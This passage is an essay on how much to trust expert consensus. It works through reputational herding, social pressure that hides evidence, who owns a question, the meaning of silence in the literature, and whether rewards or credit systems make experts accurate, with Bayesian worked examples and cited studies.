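Few professions are that slavish, but even a small chance of a shared error weakens a consensus more than one might expect. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain. Archaeologists want to know whether it was made in Britain or Italy, and at first they consider the two equally likely. Their chemical test for British clay is right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as the toxicologists. But 1% of pots, half of them British, came from workshops that added the chemical the test detects during production. Those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

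The first few positive results make a British origin more probable, and the probability peaks at about 95% after five. It then falls, because an ordinary British pot should fail the test about three times in ten, so the odd workshops better explain a long unbroken run. The probability is 90% after ten positive results and 62% after twenty, and it keeps falling toward 50%. The ratio for ten positive results would be 4,800 if they were independent, but a 1% chance of a shared failure cuts it to 9.

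Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. If the suspect was 50% likely to be guilty beforehand, and there is a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up badly, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the court acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty.

Toxicologists might all test an additive on the same breed of laboratory rat, which happens to tolerate it. They could then all be wrong, even if each had bet her own money on the answer. Rewards for accuracy can make people look harder for such a flaw, but they don't make the existing verdicts independent. So a reader needs to ask about shared sources and methods as well as about money. The same applies to the dissenters, who may all be relying on one bad study.

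### Experts who want to look accurate

In the cases so far, λ has been low because someone paid for a particular answer. Economists have found that λ can fall just as far among experts who only want a reputation for being good at their job.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes copy one another's investments and ignore what they know themselves. In their model, each manager is either smart or dumb and doesn't know which. Smart managers all see part of the same truth, while dumb ones see unrelated noise, so two smart managers tend to agree. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore raises the suspicion that at least one of them is dumb. If both make the same mistake, people can blame bad luck. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums this up as "share the blame". Although the copying is rational for the managers,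 it is wasteful for everyone else. Hanson suspected something similar of the geologists who kept quiet about continental drift, although he had no formal model.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers to make correlated errors. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that in general it doesn't. To illustrate their reasoning with the 70% accuracy used above, suppose a project has a 60% chance of succeeding. The first manager's evidence is good and she invests, which raises the probability to 78% for anyone watching. The second manager's evidence is bad, which brings it back down to 60% for her. She is still more likely to look clever if she invests, so she invests, and would have done so whatever her evidence was. An observer therefore learns nothing about the project from her decision and would be wrong to count the two investments as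 independent endorsements. If success would earn the firm $1 million and failure would lose it $2 million, her decision loses the firm $200,000 on average.

Ottaviani and Sørensen compare this with statistical herding, which doesn't involve reputation. Suppose the toxicologists announce their verdicts one after another, starting from even odds, and each wants only to get the answer right. If the first two follow their own evidence and say "safe", a third whose evidence points to danger should still say "safe", since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred verdicts then have a ratio of 2.33², or about 5.4, and if the additive is dangerous, there is a 9% chance that the first two were both wrong and everyone else followed them. An incentive for accuracy won't prevent this, but asking the toxicologists separately, before they hear from one another,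 would.

In a later paper, *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) consider a single expert with nobody to copy. She sees some private evidence and gives her opinion. Later the truth comes out, and an evaluator compares it with what she said and revises his view of her ability, which is all she cares about. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that she will seldom be completely honest, even though she has a reason to be right and somebody checks.

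In their simplest case there are two possible answers. Let t be the expert's expected ability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for someone who is always right, so that she is right with probability (1 + t)/2. She can be honest only if the prior probability of each answer lies between

(1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2

For a toxicologist who is right 70% of the time, t is 0.4 and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose everyone already thinks the additive is 80% likely to be safe, and her evidence points to danger. Her own probability of safety falls only to 0.24/0.38, about 63%. Saying "safe" is still better for her reputation, so she says it. Every colleague reasons the same way, so λ is effectively zero and the profession's consensus only repeats what the public already believed.

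Ownership, incentive and feedback can all be present here, and a reader can still learn nothing new from the consensus. This is a serious problem for the view that these three conditions are enough to make a consensus trustworthy. How much a reader can learn depends heavily on the form of the reward. Suppose the toxicologist could trade in a market of the kind Hanson proposed, at a price that implied 80%. She would expect to profit by selling until the price fell to 63%, and her evidence would become public.

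Outside the two-answer case, evidence usually comes in degrees, and full honesty is then impossible for almost any combination of prior belief and concern for reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in their main examples experts lean towards what people already expect, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 1999), an earlier version of the theory, concludes that an expert can credibly convey the direction of her evidence but not its strength. Honesty survives, however, if nobody has any prior opinion, and suitable payments could restore it. An audience that understands the experts' incentives isn't fooled, since it discounts what it hears, but it learns less than it might have.

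Participants followed the theory in part when they played a laboratory version of the game in Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Reporters told the truth more often when the answer was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but the results also showed two patterns it had not predicted. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that decision makers who already have a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and can better withstand a failure. If that holds for experts, an eminent toxicologist's agreement is more informative than a junior colleague's.

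### Pressure that hides evidence

Experts can also be sincere and still mislead. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi describes three engineers who look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three have two reasons to think the dam will hold, since they know that the materials are right and the structure is well built. Each also knows one reason to think it will break, but keeps it to herself because nobody welcomes bad news about the dam. One knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that no one has maintained the outlet pipe properly.

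If all five reasons carry equal weight, the evidence favours a break by three to two. But each engineer sees both reasons to think the dam will hold and only one reason to expect a break, so each sincerely concludes that it will hold. In the model, λ is 1 because all three report what their evidence suggests. The pressure had already kept them from pooling what they knew, so anyone who adds up their verdicts counts the same two reassuring facts three times.

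Joshi concludes that if people face a penalty for offering evidence against a claim, everyone else should be less confident in the claim than the visible evidence would warrant. He compares this to drawing ten marbles from the top of a jar and getting eight blue and two red. The draw is good evidence that most of the marbles are blue, until you learn that the red ones are heavier and sink when someone shakes the jar. Pressure can also stop people from looking for contrary evidence. He calls such pressure a partial reason for doubt, which other facts may outweigh.

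One objection is that social pressure often helps. If a small, sloppy study links a vaccine to autism, people who discourage its spread are probably protecting others from a mistake. Joshi accepts this where real experts have already taken the misleading evidence into account, but he says we then have to ask whether those experts are free to share evidence with one another. He judges the pressure by whether it depends on the quality of the work. It is useful if a researcher loses a job over bad statistics, but harmful if the researcher loses it over a rigorous study with an unwelcome conclusion. Joshi admits that outsiders will often struggle to tell these cases apart. As a rough guide, he suggests being more suspicious where experts have an emotional stake in the answer, as in politics, than where they don't, as with the conductivity of metals.

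A blog post, *social obfuscations* (2022), criticizes a related argument in which Joshi casts doubt on beliefs that are hard to verify, attract intense social scrutiny and do an individual almost no harm if they are wrong. The post objects that every claim has its own quirks, and that debunking a whole field of claims at once is almost always a category mistake. This seems right as a warning against applying one value of λ to an entire profession, since toxicologists may speak freely about one additive and guardedly about another. But the objection doesn't help defend a particular consensus if there is good evidence of pressure on that question.

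Joshi has since argued that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts visibly answer objections, including poor ones. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that this wouldn't help, because a layperson who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer to it either. He thinks laypeople can instead reason that if an objection were good, somebody would have dealt with it by now. For this to work, the experts must notice good objections and change their minds in response, and the news must reach the public. Levy accepts that news of small corrections often won't. A new date for a Bronze Age eruption might go unreported, but a reversal on whether the climate is warming would be reported.

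The toxicologist example shows roughly how much this thought is worth. If the additive is dangerous and all ten toxicologists speak freely, the chance that none of them says so is about six in a million. At λ = 0.2 the chance is 22%, so their silence is only mildly reassuring. With a hundred toxicologists, the chance of silence falls below one in three million even at λ = 0.2, provided they don't all have the same reason to keep quiet. Levy concedes that reliance on coverage, as he calls it, is justified only when the experts are reliable. Someone who uses it to dismiss an objection may feel exactly the same whether the science is good and the objection bad, or the reverse.

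## Ownership: whose job it is to answer

On many questions there is no consensus to weigh, because nobody has the job of producing one. Owning a question, as the lift inspector does, has three parts. The owner has a mandate, meaning that it is their job to answer and other people expect them to. They are qualified to answer, or they employ people who are. And they suffer some consequence if they answer badly or not at all.

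The consequences overlap with an incentive for accuracy but are cruder. An inspector is held responsible more for being diligent than for being right. If he signs the certificate without visiting the building, he may lose his licence, but if he looks carefully and still misses a hairline crack, he will probably keep it.

A retired engineer may be qualified to judge the balconies in his building, but he has no mandate. A village council may have to decide whether a well is safe even though it has no chemist. A mandate without consequences is harder to spot because from outside it looks like ownership, with an office, a staff and published answers. The Bank of Japan was in this position if Slate Star Codex is right that its governors had "no particular incentive to get things right".

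The same review describes a case from American medicine. Some babies can't digest food and need nutrients through a vein. According to Yudkowsky, the only fluid the US Food and Drug Administration had approved for them contained fats that killed many of them, although doctors had long known of a cheap and safer mixture. The agency had a mandate and qualified staff, but hardly anyone could penalize it for a bad decision. Slate Star Codex guesses that 10,000 parents might be affected. If a tenth of them look up the research, and a tenth of those can tell the true warning from the false ones, only 100 are left to complain. Lack of concern wasn't the problem, since Yudkowsky mentions parents who drove for hours every month to buy the better fluid.

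### The project that nobody does

Many questions are not even anyone's job to answer. Yudkowsky's model of academic research shows how a valuable project can then go undone in a field full of hard-working people.

Every project in the model needs a researcher and a funder. Researchers want citations, which help them get tenure, and there are enough researchers that somebody is practically certain to take any visible project that yields two citations per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work. Most papers do far worse, and the average might be ten citations for a year's work.

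Suppose first that funders care only about health and will pay for anything that produces a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY (a year of life in full health), for $100. Ordinary researchers ignore a project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar but hardly any citations. But a researcher who cares more about health than about her career can get the money and do the work. A second altruist then takes the next most neglected project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar. The field improves with each altruist who joins it.

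Yudkowsky then changes the example so that the funders want prestige. He measures it in a joke unit, the Hawking, which is one public association with the physicist Stephen Hawking. Somebody will fund any visible project that yields at least one Hawking per $50,000. But suppose a project would produce 100 QALYs per dollar, with few citations and little prestige. An altruistic researcher can't find anyone to fund it, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher to do it.

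A hypothetical example shows how much difference the second obstacle makes. Suppose that a field has a thousand researchers, that 1% of researchers and 1% of funders are altruists, and that each researcher has time to apply to five funders. If all the funders cared about health, all ten altruistic researchers would get their money. If only 1% of funders do, each of the ten has about a 5% chance of reaching one of them (1 − 0.99⁵), so on average they will start about 0.5 projects in total.

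Altruists would do better if they could find each other easily, but an owner doesn't have to look for anyone. An institute with a mandate to reduce a particular disease, its own budget and salaried scientists both funds and does the research, so the project needs only one decision.

Yudkowsky admits that the model is oversimplified. Real research involves more than two kinds of people, and he assumes that funders want prestige, though he cites Hanson's argument that most academic funders do. He also concedes that even a project that would bring plenty of citations and prestige might go undone, because researchers and funders find each other much less efficiently than buyers and sellers of shares. No one in the model has to be cynical, since researchers may be too busy with their next paper to think about the neglected project. We can't use the model to work out how many such projects there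 are in any real field.

### What silence shows

An outsider who finds that nobody has written about their idea has to decide why. Yudkowsky was in this position when he thought of treating his wife's winter depression with much more light. The standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a light box giving 10,000 lux (a measure of how strongly light falls on a surface), hadn't worked for her. He estimated that a better treatment could help about nine million Americans at roughly $1,000 each. A modest person would conclude that if the idea worked, somebody would already be selling it.

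Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works out when a lack of evidence for something is evidence against it. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. But someone who never looks outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear has come, so he learns nothing from not seeing any. Similarly, a drug's lack of known side effects shouldn't reassure anyone if nobody has looked for them.

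With an idea, more has to happen before the outsider hears of it. Someone must test it, they must publish the result, and the outsider must find the publication. Let t, p and s be the probabilities of these steps, each assuming that the previous one has happened. If the idea is good, he hears of it with probability t × p × s. If it is bad, assume for the moment that he hears nothing. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

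P(silence if the idea is good) / P(silence if it is bad) = 1 − tps

Suppose p and s are both 0.9. On a question with an owner, t might be 0.95, which makes the ratio 0.23. An outsider who thought his idea had a 50% chance of working should lower that estimate to 19%. On a question without an owner, t might be only 0.1. The ratio is then 0.92, and he should lower his estimate only to 48%. The LessWrong post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* makes the general point that as the chance of seeing a piece of evidence approaches zero, so does the effect of not seeing it.

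But researchers sometimes publish failures. If they published failures as readily as successes, complete silence would show only that nobody had tested the idea or that the outsider had searched badly, and the ratio would be 1 even on a question with an owner. Silence therefore counts against an idea only to the extent that researchers report successes more often than failures. If they publish 30% of failures and 90% of successes, the ratio on the owned question is 0.23/0.74 = 0.31, and the outsider should lower his 50% to 24%.

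Levy's thought that somebody would have dealt with a good objection by now is likewise worth little on a question that nobody studies.

Yudkowsky thought t was low. He searched online, found nothing and hung up the bulbs, which he says mostly cured his wife's depression. Later he paid $6 for a used collection of papers on the condition and found nothing in it either. Even so, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if some researcher had tried more light, and that he would hesitate to bet either way at odds far from even.

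He was right to be cautious. Swedish researchers were developing brightly lit treatment rooms for winter depression in the 1980s and 1990s. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life with Bright Light* (Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg, 2011) cites a survey in which 39 of the 99 psychiatric departments that replied offered the treatment. The rooms ranged from about 1,500 to 6,000 lux, and Yudkowsky's flat reached roughly 2,000. The Swedish patients sat in the room each morning for ten days, while Yudkowsky lit his home all day, but other people had already thought of lighting the whole room. He missed this partly because his search was too narrow, so in the formula his s was low as well as his t.

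Answering part of the question was even the job of a Swedish council that assesses medical treatments. It reviewed the evidence in 2004 and 2007, judged it insufficient, particularly for light rooms, and called for more controlled trials, which others would have to run. Researchers had published only two trials of light rooms by then.

Rastad and colleagues were among those who did. According to *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, symptoms fell by at least half in 13 of the 24 people treated and in none of the 24 in the comparison group. The comparison group knew it was on a waiting list, so hope may explain some of the difference.

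Yudkowsky's own version eventually got a trial too. Readers of his book took up the idea and he helped them find funding. This fits his model rather well, since it took someone outside the usual system to bring willing researchers and funders together. *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a review of treatments for depression, describes the result. Some of the 62 participants had bright light at home for six hours a day, the others used an ordinary light box for half an hour, and the two treatments worked about equally well. The idea was worth testing, but this result gives no reason to think it beats a light box for most patients. The trial wasn't designed to test whether it helps people for whom a light box has failed, as it had for Yudkowsky's wife, since many of the participants were given a light box.

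### Missing experts and mistaken experts

Yudkowsky claimed that the experts hadn't looked into light, but that they had looked into Japanese monetary policy and got it wrong. Lewis calls the first a "surprising absence of expertise" and the second a "surprising error of expertise".

An outsider has less to prove when he claims that hardly anyone has studied a question than when he claims that the experts got it wrong. If the question has been neglected, a few months of reading may take him further than anybody else has gone. To claim an error, he has to explain why people who know more than he does reached the wrong answer. Lewis describes this as arguing that whatever produces experts in the field also pushes them away from the truth.

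Lewis's example is free will. Philosophers who believe in God are especially likely to think that we can't have free will if earlier causes determine everything we do. A reader who is sure that belief in God is irrational might discount their views. But he points out that the remaining philosophers are far from unanimous, so even this reader shouldn't be very confident that the opposite view is right.

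If nobody has the job of answering a question, that is mainly a reason to suspect that there is no consensus on it. Without a consensus, step 4 of the argument, which says that the consensus is weak evidence, does not apply. The outsider then needs to know whether anyone else has a better claim to answer than he does.

### The experts next door

Lewis thinks that somebody usually does. He says that public health experts generally know a great deal about what smoking does to people and much less about what nicotine does. He offers no data for this, but suppose he is right. An outsider who spends a few months reading about nicotine might come to know more about it than the typical public health expert, and conclude that he knows more than anyone. But other health researchers, perhaps scattered across several specialities, do know about nicotine, and it could take him far longer to learn as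 much as they have. In the case of light, the Swedish psychiatrists were the equivalent experts.

Experts can be useful even when they haven't studied the exact question. Lewis once estimated how many years of healthy life a doctor saves over a career, and he thought he might be the world's leading expert on this because almost nobody else had looked into it. He still checked his estimate against the general view among experts that medical practice had played only a minor part in improving human health, and was reassured that the two agreed. He also imagined many equally reasonable people examining his work, and lowered his confidence because such people often distrust the kind of statistical methods he had used.

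Experts in a neighbouring field can know far more than an outsider and still lack the one piece of knowledge that matters. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, would have said yes.

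The explosives experts knew about chemical reactions, none of which releases as much energy as a nuclear bomb. They would have said such a bomb was impossible whether or not it was, so their answer had a likelihood ratio close to 1, however skilled they were. Researchers who study nicotine for a living are much less likely to have such a gap in their knowledge of nicotine.

Lewis suggests two checks for an outsider choosing between such groups. The first is whether members of either group changed their minds after talking to the other. The second is what a third party with access to both decided, and he notes that the American and German governments sided with the physicists. Neither check would have helped an ordinary citizen at the time, because the work was secret.

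Splitting the question can also help. Lewis mentions astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they weren't experts on whether anyone could build an engine to supply it. An outsider could have taken the required acceleration from the astronomers and asked the rocket scientists about the engine.

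Lewis concedes that choosing the right group takes some understanding of the subject, so the outsider can't avoid using his own judgment. But in both examples the people with the right answer were other experts. Someone who merely distrusted the explosives experts would still have needed a physicist to tell him about nuclear fission.

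## Incentives: whether paying for accuracy produces it

Suppose a question does have an owner, such as an agency that must rule on food additives. Step 2 of the argument is that the agency's toxicologists also need a reward for being right. A reward can improve their answers in three ways. It can make them try harder (effort), make them say what they already believe (honesty), or change who answers, because people who are good at the task prosper and the others drop out (selection).

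The effect of a bonus depends heavily on whether it improves the experts' evidence or gets more of them to report it. In the earlier case, only a fifth of toxicologists report their evidence and the rest always say "safe", so ten "safe" verdicts have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If a bonus makes them all work harder and the accuracy of their evidence rises from 70% to 80%, but still only a fifth report it, the ratio rises only to 3.8. If the bonus leaves their accuracy at 70% but gets them all to report their evidence, the ratio rises to about 4,800.

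Each effect needs its own kind of evidence. To test effort, an experimenter can pay a random half of the subjects for correct answers to questions nobody has a reason to lie about. To test honesty, she needs questions people do have a reason to lie about, and their answers must change too fast for learning to explain the change. Neither experiment can detect selection, because random assignment puts the same sort of people in both groups. To test selection, she has to let people win, lose and leave over many questions, and see whether the accurate ones end up with more influence.

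### Effort

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much subjects earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, although pay often reduced the number of wild answers. Pay helped most on tasks where people do better by trying harder. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 checks that an auditor might make. Those who earned about ten cents an item later recalled 12.0 of them, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the items on a new list, pay made little difference (16.3 against 15.8).

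Forecasting from several clues is closer to what experts do, but pay has a worse record there. Camerer and Hogarth count two cases in which it improved such predictions and four in which it harmed them. They describe an experiment by Robert Ashton in which people predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial figures. A prize for the best two performers raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. Feedback did almost as well, at 5.55. Other subjects were also given a formula, and they averaged 6.38 correct ratings without a prize and 6.04 with one. People who badly want to win tend to second-guess a formula even when they would do better to follow it.

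Camerer and Hogarth explain this by comparing thinking to production, which needs both labour and capital. Pay buys more effort, which is the labour, but people can't do much with it if they lack know-how, which is the capital. They call their review informal because they mostly included studies they happened to know about. They also note that an experiment lasting a few hours gives nobody time to take a class or practise, so it may understate the effect of a lasting reward.

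Economists often respond to such results by saying that the stakes were too small. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this objection with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer very large rewards. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

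In one question, students had to give the probability that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so the answer is 8/103, or just under 8%. People usually guess far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is.

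With the large bonus, students spent about 40% longer on the questions. But only about a tenth of them came close to the right answer on the cancer question and a similar one, whichever bonus they were offered. The only clear improvement was on trick questions, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. In one of these, a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think of 10. Before seeing these results, 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25%, and the large one by another 25%.

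The students couldn't look up the method or ask a statistician. A hospital that lost $130 for every wrong answer would probably teach its staff the calculation within a week. So the Nairobi experiment is poor evidence about what an institution can do with a reward and plenty of time. But it does count against the idea that experts must be careless if nobody pays them to be right, since most of the students' mistakes had little to do with carelessness.

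### Honesty

In 2010, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats told a polling firm that Barack Obama was born abroad. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) wanted to know how many people believe such answers and how many give them only to support their party. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics and rewarded some of them for correct answers. In the first of two experiments, the reward was a better chance in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, according to the economics blog post *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). The gap between the parties' answers shrank by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other.

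Their model explains why some of the gap remained. Suppose a Democrat thinks that the answer flattering to her party has probability p of being true. She puts a value c on cheering, measured against a value of 1 for telling the truth, and the reward for a correct answer is worth I on the same scale. She gives the flattering answer if

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.3 and there is no reward, she cheers whenever c is at least 0.4. A reward of I = 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so a mild partisan starts answering honestly. But if she has no idea which answer is true, p is 0.5 and she is equally likely to win whether or not she cheers, so the threshold is zero however large the reward.

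In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know. The gap among these people was about 80% smaller than among those who got no reward. In the published version, they conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know. The payments showed that much of the disagreement was pretended, but they didn't make anyone better informed.

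Money may not be necessary for accuracy. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked two national samples about the state of the economy. Paying for accuracy reduced the partisan differences in their answers, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Among experts, a professional norm of candour might likewise partly substitute for a reward.

These are the strongest results in favour of step 2, but a survey respondent gives up very little by being honest, while a toxicologist might lose her next contract. In the model, someone with c = 5 and p = 0.3 won't switch until I exceeds 11.5. In all these experiments, the researchers already had the right answers, so they knew whom to pay.

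### Selection

Much of the reliability of share prices comes from trading firms keeping the people who do well and sacking the others. This selection would not show up in a two-hour experiment with students.

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) came closer to testing whether paying for accuracy produces it. The study compared two online exchanges where people traded on the winners of 208 American football games, one with traders' own money and the other with play money. The two sets of prices were about equally accurate, and both beat nearly all the individual forecasters who predicted the same games.

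This counts against the idea that accuracy requires large sums of money, but it is consistent with the idea that markets work by giving more influence to accurate traders. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that cash may give traders more reason to look for information, while play-money markets may weight their opinions better. Traders can build up a fortune in play money only by being right, whereas a poor forecaster with a high salary can keep adding money to a real-money account.

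To estimate how long this takes, suppose that ten of a hundred traders are right 70% of the time, the others toss coins, and everyone stakes a tenth of their money on each question at even odds. A skilled trader's money grows by an average of 4% a question (0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.04), while a coin-tosser's stays level. The skilled traders start with 10% of the money and can expect to have about 14% after ten questions and about 85% after a hundred. Selection therefore needs many settled questions, which football provides every week.

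Football fans may also enjoy predicting games so much that cash adds little incentive. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. Perhaps people need more of a reason to study things they don't already follow.

### Scientists who work for credit

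In Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita pointed out to Hanson that journals can hardly avoid rewarding scientists before anyone knows whether they are right. Journals can't select papers for the accuracy of their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so they have to judge the quality of the work. The scientist's reward is credit, meaning her colleagues' recognition and the jobs and grants that follow.

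Scientists who seek credit can still move their colleagues towards the truth. In *An Economic Model of Scientific Activity and Truth Acquisition* (1991), Alvin Goldman and the mathematician Moshe Shaked modelled scientists who want only the credit they get for changing their colleagues' minds, which grows with the size of the change. Goldman and Shaked found that if the colleagues interpret the evidence correctly, these scientists will on the whole bring them closer to the truth, though scientists who cared only about truth would do somewhat better.

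For example, a toxicologist might choose between two tests of whether an additive is safe, one right 70% of the time and the other 90%. If her colleagues start out 50% sure that it is safe, the weaker test will move them 20 percentage points up or down and the better test 40, so she gets twice the credit for using the better one. Her colleagues benefit too, because their average squared error, the measure used earlier for the oak tree, falls from 0.25 to 0.09 with the better test but only to 0.21 with the weaker one.

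But suppose she uses the weaker test and writes it up so persuasively that everyone thinks the test is right 90% of the time. Her colleagues again move by 40 points, and she gets the same double credit. Their average squared error is now 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if they had never read her paper.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends another feature of the credit system, the priority rule. The first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, and someone who makes it a week later gets none. Strevens argues that this helps to spread scientists across different approaches, even though it looks unfair. For example, ten equally good laboratories might be looking for the cause of a disease, with a 70% chance that method A will find it and a 30% chance that method B will. If each laboratory got credit just for choosing the right method,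 all ten would choose A. If only the first to succeed gets credit, a laboratory that joins a crowd has less chance of winning. With seven on A and three on B, each has a one in ten chance and none would gain by switching, so some laboratory is working on whichever method turns out to be right.

The same rule penalizes scientists who take time to check their results. Remco Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, argues that it rewards speed and impact at the expense of reproducibility. Suppose a scientist has a result that is 50% likely to be correct. Another month of checking would raise that to 90% but carry a 20% risk that a rival publishes first. If nobody will notice a mistake, publishing now earns one unit of credit and checking first earns an expected 0.8, so she publishes. If a mistaken result always loses its credit, publishing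 now earns an expected 0.5 and checking first earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so she checks.

The system can go wrong even if scientists don't think like this. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016) simulated laboratories in which those that publish most are the most likely to train people who start new laboratories, and the new laboratories copy their methods. Careful work takes longer, so careless laboratories publish more and their methods take over in time, although nobody in the simulation cheats or tries to get ahead. When some laboratories repeated others' experiments, and those whose results failed to replicate lost credit, methods still deteriorated, but more slowly. Selection made the football markets more accurate, but here it favours publishing more over working carefully.

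A hypothetical example of two laboratories shows how good readers would have to be at catching errors. Each laboratory tests ideas, one in ten of which is true, and publishes only positive results.

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested a year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of detecting a true effect | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 20% |
| True findings published a year | 0.16 | 0.16 |
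| False findings published a year | 0.09 | 0.72 |

They make equally many real discoveries, but the careless laboratory publishes three and a half times as many papers. Let d be the share of false findings that readers catch, and k the number of papers' worth of credit that a laboratory loses for each one. The careful laboratory comes out ahead only if

0.25 − 0.09dk > 0.88 − 0.72dk

which simplifies to dk > 1. If a laboratory loses only the credit for the false paper itself, k is 1, and carefulness doesn't pay even when readers catch every error. If each exposed error costs it five papers' worth of credit, readers need to catch more than a fifth of them.

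So Goldman and Shaked's optimism and Heesen's pessimism are compatible, because both depend on whether the people who give credit can detect errors and do so in time. A hiring committee may count a candidate's papers five years before anyone fails to replicate them. People outside a field can sometimes predict which of its findings will fail to replicate, so the information may exist without affecting anyone's career. A layperson deciding how far to trust a scientific consensus should therefore give much more weight to how easily specialists in that field can catch one another's mistakes than to the fact that nobody pays them directly for being right.

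### The dispute over betting markets for science

Hanson's betting markets would pay for accuracy directly. In *Prediction Markets for Science*, Michael Thicke (2017) says he thinks their promise for science is "largely illusory". He agrees that peer review is biased and that scientists sometimes reach a consensus without good reason, and he accepts that such markets have predicted political events remarkably well. Hanson answered him in a blog post, *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection*.

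Thicke argues that markets work best on short-term questions, while scientific ones often take decades to settle. Few people trade on distant events, and prices drift towards 50%. Suppose everyone is 95% sure that a theory will be vindicated in twenty years, and could earn 3% a year elsewhere. A coupon that pays $1 if the theory is vindicated is worth about 53 cents today (0.95/1.03²⁰), and the opposite coupon is worth less than 3 cents. Nobody gains by buying the first coupon for more than 53 cents, or by betting against it when it sells for less than 97 cents, so its price could be anywhere in between.

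Hanson replies that a predictable distortion is harmless, because readers can reverse it. That works if the distortion is always the same size, but here the same belief is compatible with a price of 60 cents or 90 cents. An exchange could fix much of the problem by paying interest on the stakes. Hanson's stronger argument is that every institution can reward short-term accuracy more easily than long-term accuracy, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer peer review.

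Thicke also worries about what the bets would measure. A market on global warming has to settle bets by a definite measure, such as the average surface air temperature. That measure can diverge from the temperature of the planet as a whole, and a reader who doesn't know the subject won't notice the difference. Hanson answers that abstracts and news reports mislead outsiders too.

Thicke's remaining objection is that markets could damage science. Researchers might turn to short-term, quantitative questions because they could make money on them, and keep their data secret until they had placed their bets. Hanson thinks any reward tempts people to hold information back until it benefits them most, and scientists already have rewards. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether markets would increase or reduce secrecy. A reader of the post also objected that adopting a slightly better system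 now might make it harder to adopt a much better one ten years later.

Hanson dealt with the shortage of traders long before Thicke wrote. *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson 1995) discusses a statistical study suggested by David Levy, one of his commentators, of whether spending on sport or on science does more for productivity. Under peer review, Levy would write a proposal and wait for experts to judge it. Under Hanson's scheme, a patron would pay for an automatic trader that always offers to buy and sell coupons on future productivity. Levy could do his study, find that the price was wrong and trade until it matched his findings. He could expect a profit even if nobody else ever traded, and the patron's losses would in effect be his prize.

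Another commentator, Arthur Diamond, thought that donors would need the rare skill of knowing which problems scientists can solve. Hanson answered that donors could offer prizes for every important problem they could think of, because an unclaimed prize costs them little. Diamond and Stephen Dukes worried about how long researchers would have to wait for their winnings. Hanson accepted that somebody has to bear this risk. A patron who pays a salary bears the risk but gives the researcher the weakest incentive. A distant prize gives the strongest incentive, but the researcher may run out of money while working for it. Hanson leaned towards letting large laboratories take the risk, since they can borrow.

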